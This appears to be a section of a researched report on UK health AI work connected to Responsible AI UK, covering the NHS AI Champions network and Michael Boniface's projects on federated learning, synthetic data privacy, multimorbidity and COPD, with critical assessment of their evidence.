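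Kourtzi's BrainHealthX is an AI tool that combines several kinds of data to predict dementia early and identify which patients would benefit from which treatment. Kourtzi is one of three fellows sharing just over £300,000, according to RAi UK's *Responsible Ai UK Awards over £300,000 to Enterprise Fellows*, and the fellowship is meant to turn the tool into a system that clinics can use. RAi UK's publication list links the fellowships to a 2025 paper whose title reports that AI-guided grouping of patients improved outcomes and efficiency in AMARANTH, an Alzheimer's trial. Because this result concerns clinical trials, the approach would need separate testing in routine care.

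### The working group and the NHS AI Champions

RAi UK's Health and Social Care Working Group tries to build a network of people who can choose AI tools for hospitals and use them well after research projects end. Its first chair, Prokar Dasgupta, a professor of surgery at King's College London, remains a member. Nicholas Raison, a urological surgeon also at King's, now chairs the group. Findlay MacAskill of Guy's and St Thomas' is its national specialty adviser, and Nitin Shrotri, a retired urologist, coordinates the Champions.

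The group launched the AI Champions at its June 2024 symposium. RAi UK's *AI Champions announced to drive responsible artificial intelligence in UK health* lists the first twelve, including Raison, Shrotri and Calinescu of DOMINOS. Dasgupta wanted a Champion in every hospital trust and GP practice because he thought AI would become popular and effective in the NHS only if it had grassroots support.

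The first twelve Champions were a narrow group for that ambition. At least four were urologists, and RAi UK described none of them as a GP or nurse. The network had grown to more than 60 Champions by the 2025 annual report and more than 150 by August 2026, when RAi UK said it covered primary care, community services, mental health, acute hospitals and social care. The aim is now one Champion in every NHS trust. The totals may include some people outside the NHS, because a chart in the 2025 report shows Champions in Belgium, France, Italy, India and the US.

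Champions are advocates and advisers within their own organisations. They may:

- explain to colleagues what AI can do and train them to use it
- check that a project follows national policy and ethical standards
- involve patients and carers
- help write local or national policies
- monitor how AI affects patients' outcomes, fairness and efficiency
- share what they learn with other Champions.

RAi UK presents these as possible areas of involvement, so a Champion does not have to do all of them. A Champion who spends a day a week reviewing new tools and one who only attends meetings would each count once in the total.

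RAi UK has published no evidence that the Champions have improved care. Its figures show how many people joined, and its statements that Champions promote safe and fair use describe their intended role. Some Champions may have local data, since their tasks can include monitoring, but RAi UK's reports include none. Researchers could compare trusts that gained an active Champion early with similar trusts that gained one later. They could measure how many unsafe or biased tools each trust rejected, how quickly it adopted useful ones and what happened to patients. RAi UK also planned a 2026 pilot of responsible AI adoption in an integrated care system, a partnership that organises health and care services in one area. The pilot could provide this kind of evidence if its organisers record how the services perform before it begins.

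## Boniface's health research and public statements since 2023

While RAi UK has been running, Boniface has worked on three large health projects and become co-director of a regional research collaboration. None of these is an RAi UK project, and their funding comes from the European Union and the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a government research funder.

| Work | Boniface's role | Funder | Dates |
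|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTHEMA | Leads Southampton's part | European Union (Horizon Europe) | December 2022 to November 2026 |
| MELD-B | One of the researchers | Probably NIHR | June 2022 to March 2026 |
| mySmartCOPD | Leads the project, but not its clinical trial | NIHR | Trial work began in March 2023 |
| ARC Wessex | Co-director | NIHR | April 2026 to April 2031 |

Only MELD-B's funder is uncertain. The University of Southampton describes the project as "AI for multiple long-term conditions", which is also the name of an NIHR funding programme. MELD-B started almost a year before RAi UK, so RAi UK cannot have made the original award.

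### SYNTHEMA: training AI without moving patients' records

More than 70% of blood diseases are rare, so one hospital may have too few patients with a particular disease to train a useful model. The SYNTHEMA project tries to solve this problem for sickle cell disease, which affects red blood cells, and acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the bone marrow. It had a budget of €7 million, according to Innovation News Network's *The SYNTHEMA project*. Boniface is the project's lead researcher at the University of Southampton, and his centre runs the work on data protection and privacy, according to the IT Innovation Centre's *SYNTHEMA* page.

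The project uses federated learning, which trains a shared model while each hospital keeps its own records:

1. A central server sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients.
3. The hospitals send back their models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model predicts.
4. The server averages the weights, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more patients, and sends out the new model for another round.

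Suppose three hospitals have 100, 300 and 600 patients, and training sets one of the weights to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. The shared weight is (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000, or 0.44.

Weights can still reveal something about the patients whose data produced them, so SYNTHEMA adds two protections. One is secure multi-party computation, which lets the server compute the combined result without seeing any one hospital's contribution. In a simple version, two hospitals agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its figure and the other subtracts it, so it cancels out in the total.

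Differential privacy adds random noise so that the result depends very little on any one patient. In its basic form, a method $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one patient, and any set of possible results $S$:

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S]$$

If ε is 0.1, including a patient makes any result at most about 11% more likely. A smaller ε protects patients better, but the extra noise usually makes the model less accurate.

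Federated learning produces a model but gives researchers outside the network no patient-level data to explore. SYNTHEMA therefore also trains models to generate synthetic data, which are records of invented patients that follow the same patterns as the real ones. In one common method, one neural network generates records while a second is trained to distinguish them from real records, and training them against each other improves both.

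Combining the two techniques can make the synthetic data less realistic. Researchers at Vicomtech, a Spanish research centre that takes part in SYNTHEMA, measured this loss using an existing dataset of 1,540 leukaemia patients (Isasa, Catalina and colleagues, 2025, *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation Under Horizontal Federated Learning Environments*). They trained two kinds of generator on all the data together, then on the same data divided among three, five, seven or ten simulated hospitals.

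Dividing the data reduced the measures of realism by up to 21% for one generator and 62% for the other. Adding more hospitals did not consistently make this worse. Privacy measures improved by up to 55% in some comparisons and worsened by up to 26% in others, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Isasa and colleagues concluded that privacy was maintained, which is a little generous because a significance test can miss a real change.

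The simulation was also easier than working with real hospitals. The team prepared all the data in one place before dividing them, and left out genetic mutations to limit the number of variables. Real hospitals may code the same laboratory test differently, and staff must resolve these differences before training can start.

By November 2025, SYNTHEMA had combined records from several European centres into two standardised datasets, installed its platform at the participating clinical sites and trained generators for both tables and medical images, according to *Synthetic generation of hematological data over federated computing frameworks*, a report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. The report describes the synthetic data as high quality but gives no patient numbers, accuracy figures or value of ε, so readers cannot judge how realistic or private the data are. It also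 calls for more clinical validation. The project was due to end on 30 November 2026, according to Vicomtech's *Synthetic generation of haematological data over federated computing frameworks*.

### The privacy risks that remain

Digital Health CRC's *De-identification techniques and Evaluation of Privacy in Synthetic Data* describes two ways synthetic patient records can expose information about real patients. In membership disclosure, an attacker works out that a particular person's record was in the training data. For SYNTHEMA's datasets, that alone could reveal that the person has sickle cell disease or leukaemia. In attribute disclosure, an attacker who already knows some facts about a person uses the synthetic data to infer another fact, such as a test result.

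Unusual patients are especially hard to protect. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *Synthetic data* that usefulness and protection sometimes can't be acceptably balanced, for example when fraud investigators need to see outliers. Rare diseases may present a similar problem, because a generator that smooths away a patient with a unique combination of symptoms protects that patient but may also remove the case doctors most need to study.

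In *Partial Automation of Data Protection and Privacy Risk Assessment*, Boniface's colleagues Carmichael and Phillips (2024) explain how they planned to assess these risks. They start with threat modelling, which means asking what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it and whether the response was good enough. They sort the risks using the Five Safes, a framework the Social Data Foundation also uses. They also consider harm to groups. For example, an insurer might use synthetic data to justify charging everyone with a disease more, even if it could not identify any of them.

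In February 2024, the team was working to extend Spyderisk, the centre's risk assessment tool, to cover networks that anonymise and synthesise data. The software would map where data flow and suggest how to treat each risk. Organisations could use its output as evidence in a data protection impact assessment, which European law requires before high-risk uses of personal data. The later CORDIS report describes checks that combine automated measures with review by clinicians, but it does not mention Spyderisk, so it is unclear how much the tool contributed. Boniface had previously led PRiAM, a project on assessing privacy risks when several organisations hold the data, according to DARE UK's *Sprint Exemplar Projects*.

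Good technical protection may not be enough for hospitals to share synthetic data. In *Rethinking Trust in Synthetic Health Data*, Declerck, Kalra and colleagues (2026) drew lessons from seven European projects, including SYNTHEMA. They found that institutions were unsure when synthetic data legally stop being personal data, and were often cautious about rare diseases. They also warned that synthetic data can reproduce biases in the original records. The article is a viewpoint based on workshops and project exchanges, so it identifies common problems without measuring how often they occur. Boniface did not co-write it.

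### MELD-B: preventing multiple long-term conditions

MELD-B, led by Simon Fraser, a professor of public health at Southampton, looked for points in life when action could stop people from developing several burdensome long-term conditions before age 65. Boniface co-wrote its plan with 22 others, *Multidisciplinary ecosystem to study lifecourse determinants and prevention of early-onset burdensome multimorbidity* (Fraser, Stannard and colleagues, 2023).

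There was already reason to look at childhood. In a study of people born in 1970, those whose fathers had unskilled jobs were 43% more likely to develop multiple conditions early than those whose fathers were professionals. But birth studies follow relatively few people, while the much larger databases of medical records contain less about patients' childhoods. MELD-B planned to connect the two:

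- About twelve professionals and twelve patients or their representatives would help decide which burdens matter and which ones medical records can capture. Agreement meant more than 75% of the group.
- AI would look for groups of people with similar conditions and burdens in two databases, one covering about 3.1 million people in Wales and the other more than 60 million patients of GP practices.
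- The team would match nearly 47,000 people from three birth studies to these groups, then look for differences in their early lives.
- Models would estimate what might have happened if, for example, a child's circumstances had improved at a particular age.

The part of the plan titled "Trustworthy and Responsible AI" covers practical safeguards such as training researchers, getting approvals and checking whether anyone could identify a patient. Readers could mistake the title for a sign of a link with RAi UK.

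*Cohort profile* describes two Welsh datasets that the team built, one of about 5.2 million people and another of about 900,000 children and young adults. Boniface co-wrote a 2024 conference abstract about them, *The SAIL MELD-B e-cohort*, with Chiovoloni, Alwan and others. The project also produced a framework of twelve areas of early life that may affect later health, including education, income and adverse experiences. It also modelled the effects of real early-life programmes.

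*Early‐Life Policies and the Prevention of Multiple Long‐Term Conditions* (Stannard, Ziauddeen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in which fifteen health workers, council staff, academics and charity workers discussed what the findings meant for policy. They saw poverty and inequality as major causes of poor health, and said that badly linked data and short political cycles hindered prevention. Their opinions are informed, but they do not show which policy would prevent the most illness. The birth studies are also limited because their members grew up between the 1950s and the 1980s, and what would have helped them may not help children now.

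### mySmartCOPD: checking treatment for lung disease

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) causes breathlessness and sudden flare-ups, and kills about 30,000 people a year in the UK. mySmartCOPD originally aimed to use AI to predict flare-ups several days ahead, according to the IT Innovation Centre's *my Smart COPD exacerbation management*. Patients could then act early. The University of Southampton's page of the same name lists Boniface as the lead researcher.

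The clinical trial tests an algorithm that checks whether a patient's inhalers match GOLD 2023, an international treatment guideline, given the patient's symptoms and past flare-ups. If a patient has had two flare-ups in a year but still uses an inhaler recommended for people with mild disease, the app would tell her to ask for a medication review, and her doctor would decide whether to change the treatment. This looks more like a check against published rules than a prediction, so a good result would not show that AI can forecast flare-ups.

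Tom Wilkinson, a Southampton medical professor, leads the trial. The researchers plan to recruit 746 users of the existing app myCOPD, according to the Health Research Authority's *mySmartCOPD V1*. Half get a version with the algorithm and half a version without it, and both groups record their symptoms for six months. The first 50 participants serve as a pilot to see whether people follow the advice. The main outcome is the share of patients whose treatment follows the guideline. The researchers will also measure flare-ups, symptoms and quality of life, which matter more to patients.

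Two features of the trial's design could make its results hard to interpret. Only the group with the algorithm can get help from "patient advocates", non-clinical staff of the app's maker who coach patients on talking to their doctors, so any benefit may come partly from the coaching. The trial also invites the app's most active users first, and the algorithm may be less useful to people who rarely open the app. Boniface and colleagues had already studied how patients' engagement with an app affects machine learning, in *Characterising user engagement with mHealth for chronic disease self-management* (Duckworth, Cliffe and colleagues, 2024).

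The trial was still recruiting in April 2026 and had published no results, according to its entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *A study to see if a digital app designed to support patients* (2025). The organisers had moved the end of recruitment from February to September 2026 and dropped one entry requirement, which suggests that recruitment was slower than planned. The entry lists October 2026 as the completion date, but this cannot be right if anyone joined in September, because each person takes part for six months. An earlier version gave June 2027 as the intended publication date.

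A similar trial gives some reason for caution. *Use of a personalised early warning decision support system* (2025) did not show that COPDPredict, an early-warning system for COPD, reduced severe flare-ups that put patients in hospital, although quality-of-life scores suggested some benefit.

### ARC Wessex

The Applied Research Collaboration (ARC) Wessex brings together universities, NHS trusts, councils and community groups in Hampshire, Dorset, the Isle of Wight and Wiltshire. In July 2025, Boniface, who had led its work on the health workforce and health systems, became co-director designate of a proposed new phase. NIHR was then still considering the application, according to the University of Southampton's *WSI Associate Director Professor Michael Boniface appointed to key research role* (2025).

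NIHR approved it that autumn. The University of Southampton's *Over £16 million for health and care research* (2025) reports a £16.3 million award to the university and the city's hospital trust, running from April 2026 to April 2031. The money funds the whole collaboration, whose main programmes cover obesity, dementia, multiple long-term conditions, addiction and "everyday data".

The new phase of NIHR ARC Wessex appears to have started as planned. Its *About us* page describes its work for 2026 to 2031 and lists Catherine Bowen as director and Boniface as co-director. John McBeth leads the data and technology theme, which is closest to Boniface's own research.

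### Public statements

Boniface's two dated statements since the TAS Hub's 2024 brochure are both about ARC Wessex. In July 2025 he said that "the innovative use of health data and technology" would help ARC Wessex's research support the government's plan to move health and social care "from analogue to digital". Much of the rest of that statement, including the hope that new ideas will transform lives, closely follows the undated one on his University of Southampton profile, but the reference to government policy is new.

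In October 2025 he said that the collaboration was working with partners "to build the systems that can use and sustain innovation", and that its approaches could spread from the region to the whole country. He was talking about health and care in general, not AI, though the work he described is close to RAi UK's interest in connecting organisations.

Neither of Boniface's two statements mentions RAi UK or the risks of advanced AI. Both are brief comments for news stories about a regional health collaboration, so the omission does not show what he thinks about either topic. The RAi UK entry in the Web Science Institute's *WSI Annual Report 2025* (2025) names only Ramchurn and Hall.
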